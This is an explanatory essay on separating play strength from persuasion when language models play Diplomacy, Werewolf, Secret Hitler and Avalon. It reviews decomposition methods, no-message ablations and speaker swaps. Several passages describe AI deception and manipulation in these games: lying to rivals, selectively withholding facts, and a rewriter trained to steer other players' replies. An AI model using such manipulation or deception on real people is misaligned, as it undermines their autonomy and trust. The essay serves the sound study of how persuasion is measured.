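# Whether a language model wins text games by persuading or by playing better

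## Play strength and persuasion in text games

In a text game, the state, moves and conversation are all conveyed in writing. Diplomacy, Werewolf and many negotiation exercises take this form online. Researchers use these games to test large language models because a model can read the position, write to the other players and submit its moves, all as text. A model can win by choosing better moves than its opponents or by writing messages that lead the other players to act in its favour. The win rate, the usual measure of success, does not show how much each contributed.

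Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program, could have succeeded because of its language or its strategic model, as Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues observed in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Later benchmarks have the same problem. The French startup Foaster.ai had seven models play Werewolf, with ten matches for each pair, and its page *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* presents the resulting Elo ratings (a scale borrowed from chess) as a signal of social intelligence. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 ranked first in the 210 games "by mastering manipulation and strategic thinking". The games support the ranking, but that explanation for it is an inference that the ranking cannot establish.

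Google DeepMind and Kaggle run a similar leaderboard. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, described Werewolf as a test of communication, negotiation and handling ambiguity. The January 2026 leaderboard had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places. It gave each model one overall rating, so a model with excellent judgement and clumsy prose could have the same rating as one with poor judgement and excellent prose.

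### Where moves and messages enter

In Diplomacy, seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), 34 provinces count as supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. The surviving players can also agree to share a draw. A power has as many armies and fleets as it had centres at the last count. Six powers start with three centres and Russia starts with four, which leaves twelve unowned. Players draw lots for their powers, and nothing else in the game depends on chance.

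Each turn opens with a talking phase, which lasts 30 minutes on the first turn and 15 minutes on later turns. Players may say or write anything, in public or in private, and no promise is binding. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they are non-binding and carry no penalty to send. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, telling it to hold, move, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. All players reveal their orders at the same time.

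The support rule in Diplomacy connects play strength and persuasion. All units are equally strong, so a lone unit cannot dislodge another. If a second unit supports the attack, the attackers have a strength of two against one and dislodge the defender. The supporting unit may belong to a different player, and a power with three units often cannot advance without such foreign support.

A message affects the board only if it leads someone to write a different order. In a small example from the rulebook, the Russian player tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia is about to leave, then orders it to hold. Germany orders its army from Berlin into Prussia and its fleet from Kiel into Berlin. The army cannot enter Prussia because the Russian army is still there, and the fleet cannot enter Berlin because the German army has not left. Russia's order was an ordinary hold that any beginner could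 have written, but both German orders failed because Germany believed the lie.

Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is a social deduction game, in which some players hide their role and the others try to find them. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a preprint on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, describes a six-player version called Secret Mafia. The mafia are a small group who know one another, while the villagers know only their own roles. At night the mafia privately agree on a victim, a doctor may protect one player, and a detective may investigate one. During the day everyone talks and then votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers usually win once all the mafia are out, and the mafia usually win once they equal the villagers in number. The moves are the night actions and the votes, and the messages are the day's discussion and the mafia's private talk at night.

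A villager has far fewer moves than a Diplomacy player. Under the common rule that a suspect leaves when more than half of the players vote against them, a villager in a game of six who has worked out the truth still needs three other players' votes. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that players in such games must both deduce correctly and persuade the others. Its method treats each turn of talk as a contest between a leader and a follower, in which the speaker chooses words by anticipating the next player's response.

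Secret Hitler combines hidden roles with policy cards. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tests language models on the five-player version, in which three players are Liberals, one is a Fascist and one is Hitler. The Fascist and Hitler know each other's identities. Each round, a president, whose office rotates, nominates a chancellor, and everybody votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards and secretly discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the other two. The Liberals win if five liberal policies are enacted or Hitler is killed. The Fascists win if six fascist policies are enacted, or if Hitler is elected chancellor after three have been. The moves are nominations, votes, discards and executive powers, and players send messages in the discussion between moves. Because the cards are drawn at random, a president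 who passes two fascist cards to the chancellor can claim to have drawn only fascist cards.

### Play, persuasion and the other uses of a message

Play strength is how good a player's moves are, given the position and what the player knows, apart from any effect of its messages. It includes listening. A villager who notices that another player's speech contradicts an earlier vote, and votes accordingly, has played well even if the villager writes nothing. It also includes signalling through moves. A Diplomacy player may support a neighbour's army without either of them sending a message, and the neighbour may well read that as an offer of friendship.

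Persuasion is changing what another player believes or does by sending messages. Researchers define it more broadly or narrowly depending on what they want to measure. Bauer uses a definition from psychology that covers changes in beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses a broader definition that includes building relationships, capturing attention and deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues needed something they could count, so they looked at single orders. They count one player as having persuaded another if the second carries out an action that the first suggested and that the second had not planned before they talked. This measure misses slower persuasion, such as winning a neighbour's trust over several turns without asking for anything.

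Taken literally, all of these definitions include messages that nobody would praise as persuasive, such as those that merely pass on useful facts. If France forwards England a note in which Germany proposed an attack on London, England will defend London. It would have done the same if it had learned of the note from anyone else, so any skill France showed was in having the information.

Other messages coordinate partners who already agree. Suppose England and France both want to drive a German army out of Belgium, with an English fleet in the North Sea and a French army in Burgundy. If each orders its own unit into Belgium, the two attacks have equal strength and neither succeeds. If France moves and England supports, the attack has a strength of two and succeeds against an unsupported defender. One message settling who moves therefore gains the pair a supply centre without changing either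 player's goal.

In the strict sense, a speaker persuades a listener when the listener did not already share the speaker's aim and the bare facts would not have changed the listener's mind. The change comes instead from the argument, the speaker's standing with the listener or a falsehood. Persuading is hard to separate from informing, because a speaker can persuade with true statements alone. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics that studies how a speaker chooses what information to reveal to a listener who reasons correctly from whatever they receive. For example, a villager who knows one fact that incriminates Eve and another that clears her can lead the other players to a wrong vote by sharing only the first.

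Most such cases can be decided by asking what the listener would do if a neutral source told them everything relevant that the speaker knew. If the listener would make the same changed choice, the message informed them. If they would go back to their original plan, the speaker's wording or choice of facts changed their decision.

Measures of persuasion need to separate it from play strength, because strong players have better facts and plans to share. For example, a player might propose a move into Sweden and offer support. The listener may accept because the move is excellent, in which case a blunt speaker with the same plan would have been just as successful. The count of adopted suggestions rises whether the listener was won over by the wording or by the quality of the plan.

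### Splitting an advantage into parts

A player can be treated as a pair of rules, a play policy *p* that picks the moves and a message policy *m* that picks the words. Software can implement the two separately. In Bauer's test environment, one player chooses its actions at random and another follows fixed rules from a strategy guide, while a language model writes the chat for both.

W(*p*, *m*) is the probability of winning with play policy *p* and message policy *m* when the rules, opponents and role assignments are held fixed. Changing any one of these conditions can change the win rate. In Bauer's games, R1 Distill 70B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, won 97.0% of its games as Hitler and 50.3% as a Liberal against the same kind of opponents. Opponents can also affect results by breaking the rules. *MINDGAMES* found that rankings in Secret Mafia partly reflected which agents survived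 other players' rule errors, and that a small subset of models made an unusually large share of those errors. An agent could therefore rank higher without playing or persuading better.

The comparison is between a model, with policies *p*₁ and *m*₁, and a reference player, with policies *p*₀ and *m*₀. The reference player might be an older model, a rule-based program or a person. The example below uses invented figures.

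| | Reference messages (*m*₀) | Model's messages (*m*₁) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference play (*p*₀)** | 40% | 46% |
| **Model's play (*p*₁)** | 55% | 70% |

An ordinary comparison of win rates fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The reference wins 40% and the model wins 70%, an advantage of 30 points. The other two cells are for hybrid players. One combines the model's moves with the reference's words, and the other does the reverse. With all four cells filled, the advantage splits as follows.

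- Play part: W(*p*₁, *m*₀) − W(*p*₀, *m*₀) = 55 − 40 = 15 points.
- Message part: W(*p*₀, *m*₁) − W(*p*₀, *m*₀) = 46 − 40 = 6 points.
- Interaction effect: W(*p*₁, *m*₁) − W(*p*₁, *m*₀) − W(*p*₀, *m*₁) + W(*p*₀, *m*₀) = 70 − 55 − 46 + 40 = 9 points.

The parts always add up to the 30-point difference in win rate, so the win rate alone can't show how large each part is. If the hybrid with the model's play had won 42% and the hybrid with its messages 66%, the split would have been 2 points for play, 26 for messages and 2 for the interaction. With hybrids at 68% and 38%, it would have been 28, −2 and 4, and the model's messages alone would have lowered the win rate. All three models win 70% to the reference's 40%. Ten thousand more games would measure those two rates more precisely but would not distinguish the models.

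The interaction effect is the part of the advantage that appears only when good play and good messages occur together. In Diplomacy, a player with a sound plan but unpersuasive messages can't get the foreign support its attack needs, while a player with persuasive messages but a poor plan gets support and wastes it on an ineffective attack. A player with both can get support for an attack that affects the outcome. A mismatch between a hybrid's messages and its moves may also inflate the measured interaction. For example, a hybrid may promise a neighbour peace and attack it the same turn, which lowers the results in the hybrid cells.

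Whichever component is swapped in last gets credit for the whole 9-point interaction effect, so the order of the swaps can change the headline result. Suppose an experimenter starts from the reference player and swaps in the model's play first. The win rate rises from 40 to 55, then to 70 when the model's messages are added. Play and messages each get 15 points, and the experimenter reports that they contributed equally. A colleague swaps in the messages first. The win rate rises from 40 to 46, then to 70 when the model's play is added. Messages get 6 points and play gets 24, and the colleague reports that play contributed four times as much. Both calculations are correct and use the same four win rates.

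Averaging over the two orders removes the dependence on order, giving play (15 + 24) / 2 = 19.5 points and messages (15 + 6) / 2 = 10.5. This is the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain among contributors by averaging over every order in which they could have joined. With two contributors, each gets half of the interaction, so play gets 15 + 4.5 and messages get 6 + 4.5. The rule is fair in a formal sense, but nothing in the games shows that half of the interaction belongs to play. The two averages also don't show whether the skills work independently or need each other, so the four cells or the three parts are more informative.

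The 100% limit on win rates can also distort the split. If the reference already wins 85% of its games and the hybrids win 97% and 95%, the play part is 12 points and the message part is 10. Without any interaction, the full model would have to win 107% of its games. Because it can't win more than 100%, the interaction can be at most −7 points, even if good play and good messages help each other in every game. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing opponents against whom the reference wins about half its games.

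The message part includes every effect of the messages, so the 6 points in the example combine any persuasion with the gains from sharing useful facts and coordinating partners. To attribute all 6 points to persuasion, a researcher needs further evidence about what the listeners knew and wanted before they received the messages.

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades speech and decisions separately in Werewolf, without playing out the hybrids. One set of questions tests whether a model takes suitable stances in its speeches, and another tests its votes and its guesses about roles. However, the answer key is the strategy of the side that won. A side can win with poor speeches and good votes, and the key then marks the poor speeches as correct. The two scores can therefore fail to separate persuasion from decision-making.

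### Two opposite errors

A strong planner can easily be mistaken for a persuasive one because it wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero relied on strategy after testing claims like the Washington Post's, which described it as "adept at negotiation and trickery". The model with the split of 28, −2 and 4 shows how large the error can be. A reporter who watched it win 70% of its games while chatting pleasantly could easily credit the chat for the wins.

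The design of Bauer's Secret Hitler study seems to rule out winning votes through messages. All five models won at least 79% of their games as Hitler, which Bauer attributes to cooperative behaviour early in the game and to persuading the others to elect them. But their opponents were four programs that keep a reputation score for every other player, from −5 to 5, and favour those with high scores. The scores change with observed actions, such as the policies a player enacts. A language model writes the programs' chat but has no part in choosing their actions. If that description is complete, nothing the tested model wrote could have won it a vote. W(*p*, *m*) would then be the same for every *m*, and the message part would be zero by construction. R1 Distill 70B's 97.0% win rate would be due to its moves, because voting and governing like a trustworthy Liberal led the programs to favour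 it.

A model can also persuade well but lose because it plays badly, so a low win rate doesn't show that it is a poor persuader. For example, a hypothetical model might win 33% of its games against the reference's 40%. Giving the reference only this model's play lowers the reference's win rate to 20%, while giving it only the model's messages raises the rate to 52%. The 7-point gap therefore splits into −20 for play, +12 for messages and +1 for the interaction. The model is more persuasive than the reference, but its weaker play outweighs that advantage.

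Bauer may have mistaken weak play for weak persuasion in concluding that current models "remain ineffective at complex, multi-turn manipulation". Part of the evidence is that models in the fascist roles tended to make moves that worsened their own side's position, and that their games ended about 40% sooner than games between people. Both findings are about play. The opponents did not respond to talk, so the games cannot show whether talk would have worked.

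Bauer does have more direct evidence. After each round, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the hidden player's messages and actions and guessed its role. R1 Distill 70B and Qwen 3 32B, the reasoning models that had won the most games, hid their role less well than the weaker players did, partly because some of their private reasoning leaked into the public chat. Such leaks would lose games against people but do no harm against programs that ignore chat, which would explain how these models could win the most games despite hiding their role poorly. The measure also partly reflects how the models played, since the guesser saw their actions and a clumsy vote can reveal a Fascist. The study is a preprint from April 2026 and tested open models from 2025 or earlier, so its results on both wins and leaks are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

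Persuasion experiments that don't involve games give another reason not to infer poor persuasion from lost games. Linch reviews a set from 2026 in which frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried to change people's minds in conversations of 8 to 15 minutes and did better than expert human persuaders. These models are newer than the ones Bauer tested, so the results do not contradict his findings. Linch also discounts the results heavily, because the set-ups were contrived and AI persuasion seems to have had much less effect outside the laboratory. He places present systems between the median person and the median professional in persuasiveness. Even a model at the lower end of that range could be an able persuader and still lose most of its Diplomacy games through bad orders.

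## Comparing games with and without messages

Researchers can measure directly what messages contribute by removing them and running the game again. If a model wins as often without messages as with them, its messages probably added little. Diplomacy already has a silent version, which players call gunboat or no-press. Werewolf also works without its daytime discussion, because the night actions and the votes remain.

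### Four message levels

Banning all messages removes several things at once, so an experimenter learns more by restricting messages in stages. The rules, opponents and scoring stay the same throughout, and at each stage every player has the same limits on messages. The win rates in this example are invented.

| Message level | What players can send | Model's win rate | Reference player's win rate |
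|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | Anything | 40% | 22% |
| Proposed moves | Only suggested or promised orders | 34% | 21% |
| Random messages | Lines copied from old games | 22% | 14% |
| Silence | Nothing | 25% | 15% |

Limiting players to proposed moves removes arguments, flattery, threats and talk of long-term friendship, but two partners can still settle which of them will enter Belgium and which will support the attack. This limit lowers the model's win rate by 6 points. Replacing the proposals with random messages that still look like they came from a rival lowers it by another 12 points. Removing messages entirely raises it by 3 points, perhaps because some players had acted on the random messages. Overall, the model's win rate is 15 points higher with full messages than with none, and proposals account for more of that difference than free conversation does.

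In the same table, the model leads the reference by 18 points with full messages and by 10 in silence. The 10-point lead is an advantage in play. The other 8 points appear only when the players can talk, because messages add 15 points to the model's win rate and 7 to the reference's. Those 8 points may come from better messages or from better plans that need a partner's help (the interaction effect). The silent game can't separate these explanations because it never pairs one player's moves with the other's messages.

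### Cicero against copies of itself

Wongkamjan and colleagues used graded message levels in 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three randomly chosen copies communicated, all at the same level, and the other four played without messages. They ran 60 games at each level.

At the highest level, the copies wrote free English. At the middle level, only messages about game actions went through. The researchers identified these with a parser that translates sentences into Abstract Meaning Representation, a formal notation for what a sentence means. At the lowest level, the program sent a random message from an earlier game with the same year, sending power and receiving power. Each game stopped after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes of communication per turn.

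The researchers scored each copy by the number of supply centres it held at the end of the game. In one example game, the communicating powers were France, Germany and Turkey, which finished with 4, 10 and 9 centres. Italy and Russia, playing silently, had 5 and 6, and Austria and England, also silent, had none. The communicating copies averaged 7.7 centres and the silent ones 2.75. This gap could come from talking or from the communicating copies having drawn better powers. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a linear regression over all the games that estimated the effects of power and message level together.

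Messages restricted to game actions did best, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). No message level differed significantly from random messages, and free English did no better than proposed moves. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6).

Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that the effect of the power was 14 times that of the best messages. That ratio is unreliable because the true gain from messages could be zero. If the gain were 0.9 centres, the top of the interval, the ratio would be about 3. A gain of that size would matter in play, since an equal share of the board is just under 5 centres. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from Cicero's messages unlikely in games among its own copies, but a modest benefit is still possible.

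The parser scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with human annotations, so it may have blocked some genuine proposals. The 0.2 figure also compares real messages with random ones rather than with no messages. If random messages confused the copies that received them, real messages could outperform random ones without being any better than sending none.

Self-play also can't show whether the messages would work on people, which only games with people can settle. Every listener was another Cicero with the same strategic model, so it could often find a good joint plan without being told, and it interpreted messages as Cicero does. A person may respond to an apology, remember a broken promise or help a neighbour who has been pleasant for three turns. In the same researchers' games against people, human players took up Cicero's suggestions somewhat more often than its copies did, so self-play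 may understate the messages' effect. It could also overstate the effect if copies share phrasing that people find odd.

### How far play alone can go

Programs built for Diplomacy without messages show how much a player can win through moves alone. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a neural network trained on more than 150,000 human games. One version then improved by playing against itself. Both versions beat popular rule-based programs, but those results are weak evidence of how either would have done against good human players.

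*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a test against people of Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus learned partly by self-play, but its training kept it close to a model of human play, because self-play alone does not prepare a program to cooperate with people. Two versions entered a 200-game tournament without messages, alongside 62 people ranging from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. This paper and the DipNet paper both appeared at peer-reviewed machine-learning conferences.

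Diplodocus shows that a program can beat strong human players without sending messages. Cicero came from the same line of research at Meta, so its wins in the full game are not by themselves evidence that it is good at persuasion. Its messages may still have helped, because opponents in the full game can also talk and may agree to attack whoever is ahead. Even a program that wins without messages in the other version might need good ones here to prevent that.

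Silent players still communicate through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an expert who recalled Diplodocus moving into an Austrian home centre early in a gunboat (no-message) game, which players would often read as an act of war. Such signalling counts as part of playing strength, so silent games measure skill at it as well as tactics.

General-purpose language models have also played both versions. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each tested model play France against six powers run by Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter open model from Mistral. Each tested model played 20 games, which ended by the game year 1925. Its score combined survival time, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. With messages, the two best models were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. o3 led by 0.65 points, well within chance (p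 = 0.79). Without messages, it led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

Chance could easily have produced the 2.45-point change in o3's lead between games with and without messages, because the two p-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for that change. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in the other do not establish a difference between the conditions. At face value, the results mean that o3 was the better player and that talking hid most of its advantage, but they do not establish that talking had this effect. The paper was under review when it appeared, and both models date from 2025.

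### When a channel changes the speaker's own play

Duffy and colleagues ran the silent games to test whether good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. They suspected so because o3's rivals stayed friendly towards it even when it had a large army. If the researchers were right, o3's diplomacy persuaded its listeners but still left it with fewer centres, because making agreements changed its own orders. Someone comparing win rates would mistake that loss for weak persuasion.

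Sending messages can also improve a language model's own moves. Writing a message gives the model an extra chance to plan, and the message then becomes part of the text it uses to choose its move. Its results may improve even if no other player pays attention to what it wrote.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports large changes of this kind in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a game in which each chose action A or B. The study used four such games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and six descriptions of the setting, such as business or international relations. For each combination of model, game and setting, 100 pairs played with messages and 100 without, making 19,200 pairs in all. In games with messages, each player wrote one non-binding sentence before every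 choice, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had written theirs.

Players switched, meaning they chose a different action from the round before, in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with messages. A player that chooses A with a fixed probability *p* each round, regardless of earlier rounds, switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That can't exceed 50%, so this kind of random choice does not explain the 63.8% rate. Two of the models were alternating between A and B. Of the players run by Qwen 2.5 7B, 91.5% switched at all nine opportunities. The table gives averages over the four games.

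| Model | Switching in silence | Switching with messages | Change in payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | +1.59 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | +1.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | +0.11 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | +0.06 |

Harmony, one of the four games, shows why this is a problem for comparisons with silent play. In Harmony, a player scores more by choosing A than B, whatever the other player does. Two players who both choose A get 5 points each, and a player who always chooses A gets at least 3. Qwen played so badly without messages that it averaged 2.37 points per round, less than this guaranteed minimum. With messages it averaged 4.68. Neither player needed persuading to choose A, so the gain of 2.3 points is not by itself evidence of persuasion.

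Lorè and colleagues ran follow-up experiments to find the reason. In the first, they took games that had included messages, changed only the latest piece of text, and used the model's action probabilities to calculate how often it would switch. Compared with no text, the partner's real message cut Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points. Qwen's own message, relabelled as its partner's, cut it by 13.1 points. Unrelated sentences about the colour of the sky and the number of sides of a square cut it by 7.4 points, but the same sentences labelled as the partner's message raised it by 8.2. So part of the benefit came from having some text, and the part that depended on content did not require the partner's own words.

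The other models responded differently. Falcon gained as much from the unrelated sentences as from real messages. The latest message made almost no difference to Granite, although messages had cut its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. The researchers suggest that earlier messages, or the model's own statements, may have made it switch less. Unrelated text labelled as a partner's message increased expected switching in all four models. Random messages can therefore do harm, so an experiment that uses them as its baseline, as the Cicero experiment did, also needs silent games.

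A second follow-up independently varied the partner's last action and the tone of its next message. Compared with a cooperative message, a selfish message raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points after the partner had played A, but lowered it by 24.3 points after the partner had played B. Because the effect of the same words depended on what had just happened, messages taken from old games may work quite differently in new ones.

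In the third study, the researchers found a pattern of activity in the later layers of Qwen and Falcon that distinguished cooperative from selfish messages. They removed it each time the model chose an action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At one layer, Qwen's switching rose from 6% to 70%. Steady play depended on that pattern, but the result does not establish that messages steady the model through it alone. The researchers also did not try removing a random pattern of the same kind for comparison.

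In an earlier preprint on the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) used the same four models and repeated the test with sampling randomness turned off. Qwen and Granite were still unstable without messages in almost every setting, so random sampling doesn't explain their instability. Messages removed nearly all of it. But Falcon, which was perfectly stable without messages, became erratic when it could send them in the setting described as social. Lore and Heydari also tried networks of 50 players, where one-word messages sometimes left Qwen and Gemma less stable than having no messages did. Shortening messages can thus hurt stability more than removing them, and an experimenter shouldn't assume that results will fall steadily from one level of messaging to the next.

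All these models are small and came out in 2024 or 2025, and both papers are preprints. Larger models may not alternate when they can't exchange messages. But the experiments show that a message channel can greatly change a player's moves, so anyone comparing games with and without messages needs to check for this effect.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a preprint from August 2026, compares games of Werewolf with and without discussion. Ten models, from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5-mini, played the same 270 deals in each condition, with the same models in the same roles. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion and 73% without it. In a third condition, which replaced each discussion turn with a private reasoning turn that no other player could see, they won 69%. Private reasoning recovered only 4 of the 17 percentage points that the villagers' side had lost. In Werewolf,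 at least, most of the loss therefore came from players no longer hearing one another, rather than from losing the chance to think in writing.

### Making the silent game a fairer test

A prompt that describes negotiations that never take place may confuse a model and make it play worse, so He and colleagues deleted the discussion phase from the rules text as well as from the game. In the negotiation experiment in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), some games give players new projects during play, normally announced at the start of the talking phase. In silent games, the program announces them just before the decision instead, so that players in both conditions know the same facts about the game.

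Even with a good prompt, a model may need practice. Fine-tuning is one way to provide it, and *DipLLM* (2025) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for Diplomacy without messages. But fine-tuning also changes the player, so the fine-tuned version would have to play at every message level. A simpler check is to count illegal orders. In Duffy and colleagues' games with messages, the engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. A much higher share in games without messages would suggest that the model played worse because the format was unfamiliar, not because it lacked allies.

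Removing the message channel also changes how the opponents play. If a model wins less often without messages, its rivals may be playing better without them, which can be mistaken for a loss of persuasive power. If it wins at least as often, it may still have relied on messages, but less than its rivals did. The size of this effect depends on the rivals. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a public channel reduced war overall, but the models used it very differently. Threats and claims of dominance made up 48.6% of GPT-5's public messages and 0.2% of Sonnet's.

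The remedy is to silence only the tested player. In Werewolf, though, a villager who says nothing while others argue may attract votes for that reason alone, so short, bland messages make a better control. Another option is to change what the tested player can read. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, shows the other side's messages in one run and hides them in another, while keeping that side's hidden type the same.

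Replaying the same deals, as He and colleagues did, also keeps differences in roles or cards from being mistaken for an effect of talk, but results still vary between replays. When they played each deal twice with discussion in their version of Survivor, a game of alliances and elimination votes, the winner changed in 73% of deals. Experimenters should also repeat the full-message games to see how much results vary when nothing has changed.

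The hardest problem is that removing messages also removes information and coordination, along with persuasion. In He and colleagues' Werewolf games, the Seer can investigate players. Without discussion, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give. They no longer had the Seer's report, which they might have believed however it was worded. In the game Dead Last, three finalists share a prize only if they all propose the same split. They agreed in 40% of finals with discussion and 2% without it. Most of that drop probably reflects lost coordination, since each finalist had to guess what the other two would propose.

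The proposed-moves level addresses coordination by letting partners settle on a plan without arguing for it. A neutral source can address information by supplying the facts. In their Werewolf test, Song and colleagues replaced the players' speeches with short summaries that kept every claim, its speaker and all public actions, but dropped commands and instructions. The same method could work in live games. Suppose the villagers win 60% of games with free discussion, 52% with neutral summaries and 35% in silence. The summaries preserve 17 of the 25 points that discussion adds, and the other 8 depend on how the players spoke.

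Those 8 points would still not include some persuasion, because a summary repeats the speaker's lies as claims and omits whatever the speaker chose to leave out. To test for this, the experimenter can add games in which the neutral source also reveals the facts the speaker withheld, and see whether the votes change. *TERMS-Bench* includes a version of this test. It varies how much the agent's instructions disclose about the other side's hidden type, and compares visible with hidden messages at each level of disclosure. Seeing the messages changed the score for inferring that type by less than 0.011 and did not improve the agents' deals. A comparison without messages would lose very little information in that setting, because the agents hardly used what the messages contained.

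## Keeping the play fixed and changing the speaker

An experimenter can replace the component that writes one player's messages and keep the component that chooses that player's moves. A change in the win rate should then come from the messages. The reverse swap keeps the writer and replaces the component that chooses moves, to measure the effect of play. Either swap changes the game much less than silencing it does, because the players can still talk to each other.

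Some game-playing programs already have one part that chooses the moves and another that writes the messages. One of them, Avalocution, plays Avalon, a social deduction game in which players vote on who goes on each of a series of quests, which hidden Evil players try to sabotage. Avalocution, described in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (2025), adds written messages to DeepRole, an older Avalon program that makes its decisions without language. The messages go only from the program to the people, so nothing the people write back can alter DeepRole's decisions. People who played against it gave favourable answers in a survey, but a survey can't show whether the messages won any games.

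### One turn with two components

Suppose a villager in Werewolf consists of a mover and a writer. The mover reads the public record, estimates how likely each player is to be a werewolf and decides to vote against Dana. It gives the writer a brief with the intended vote, the evidence for it, the facts the writer may reveal and any promises the mover will keep. The writer turns this into a speech, the other players reply, and everyone votes.

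The writer's freedom to change the message determines what the swap measures. If the writer controls only the wording, a higher win rate is a gain from phrasing. If it also chooses which facts to mention, the gain also reflects that choice. If it can claim a role or make an offer, it is making decisions that most players would call strategy. Wording and strategy are especially hard to separate in negotiation, because a price is both a move and part of a sentence. In those games, the mover should set the price and the writer should only argue for it.

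Locking the vote before the discussion guarantees the same vote under both writers, but the villager then can't react to anything it hears. More often the mover has to vote after the discussion. A new speech may then draw a different reply, which may contain evidence that rightly changes the vote. The vote may also change merely because the mover has read its own side's new wording. Showing the mover the brief instead of the finished speech prevents this.

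An experimenter can use saved games to check whether changing the writer also changes the play. Suppose the mover votes twice in each of 200 saved positions, once after reading writer A's speech and once after reading writer B's, with all the other players' messages unchanged, and the two votes agree in 188 positions. When the mover reads A's speech both times, the votes agree in 190, so changing the writer adds almost nothing to the ordinary randomness. If the votes under A and B agreed in only 150 positions, the new writer would be changing the play as well, and the win rate would again reflect both the speeches and the play.

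### A speaker trained to steer the next reply

Zhang and colleagues built a model that rewrites the speeches of existing agents for social deduction games. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafts a speech. The model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, rewrites the draft, and the other players see only the rewrite.

The training material came from games that language models had played among themselves. For each speech, a model listed three replies that the speaker would want from the next player and three that it would not want. The rewriter then produced eight versions of the speech. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, stood in for the next player and calculated the probability of each listed reply after each version. The reward for a version *u* was

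R(*u*) = Σ log P(wanted reply | *u*) − Σ log P(unwanted reply | *u*),

with each sum running over three replies. A version that doubles the probability of one wanted reply and leaves the other five alone gains log 2, or about 0.69. Training favoured versions that scored above the average of their group of eight. The reward took no account of votes or of who won, so any effect on the win rate had to come through what the next player said.

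The main test consisted of 500 matches of each of three games, with players drawn at random from a pool of six agents. One of the games, One Night Ultimate Werewolf, has a single night, discussion and vote. ReAct, one of the base agents, is a general method that prompts a model to reason before it acts. The other base agents are each designed for a specific game.

| Game | Base agent | Win rate with own messages | Win rate with rewriter | Change (points) |
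|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | ReAct | 35.0% | 39.7% | +4.7 |
| Werewolf | LSPO | 38.6% | 44.7% | +6.1 |
| Avalon | ReAct | 48.7% | 56.4% | +7.7 |
| Avalon | Strategist | 57.4% | 61.3% | +3.9 |
| One Night | ReAct | 43.1% | 45.1% | +2.0 |
| One Night | RL-ins. | 48.5% | 51.5% | +3.0 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures. If the six agents filled equal numbers of seats, each had about 580 seats in Werewolf and 420 in each of the other games. The margin of error on a change would be about 6 points in Werewolf and 7 in the others, or somewhat more, because teammates share a result. Only two of the six changes exceed those margins, and only slightly. But all six are positive, which would be unusual if the rewriter had no effect. Zhang and colleagues report larger gains for stronger base agents, but in Avalon the weaker agent gained more.

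The effect was much larger when a whole team used the rewriter. Against ReAct opponents, with 50 matches per side, a ReAct village team won 18% of its Werewolf games with its own messages and 52% with rewritten ones. In Avalon the Evil side rose from 16% to 50%, while the Good side stayed at 72%. When Gemini rewrote its own drafts to be more persuasive, without any special training, the village team won 22%. Rewriting alone therefore explains little of the rise to 52%, most of which must come from the training.

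Both versions of an agent used the same underlying model and voting method. But the paper reports no check that the votes stayed the same, and each agent votes after a discussion that includes its own rewritten speech. Some of the gain could therefore come from a change in play.

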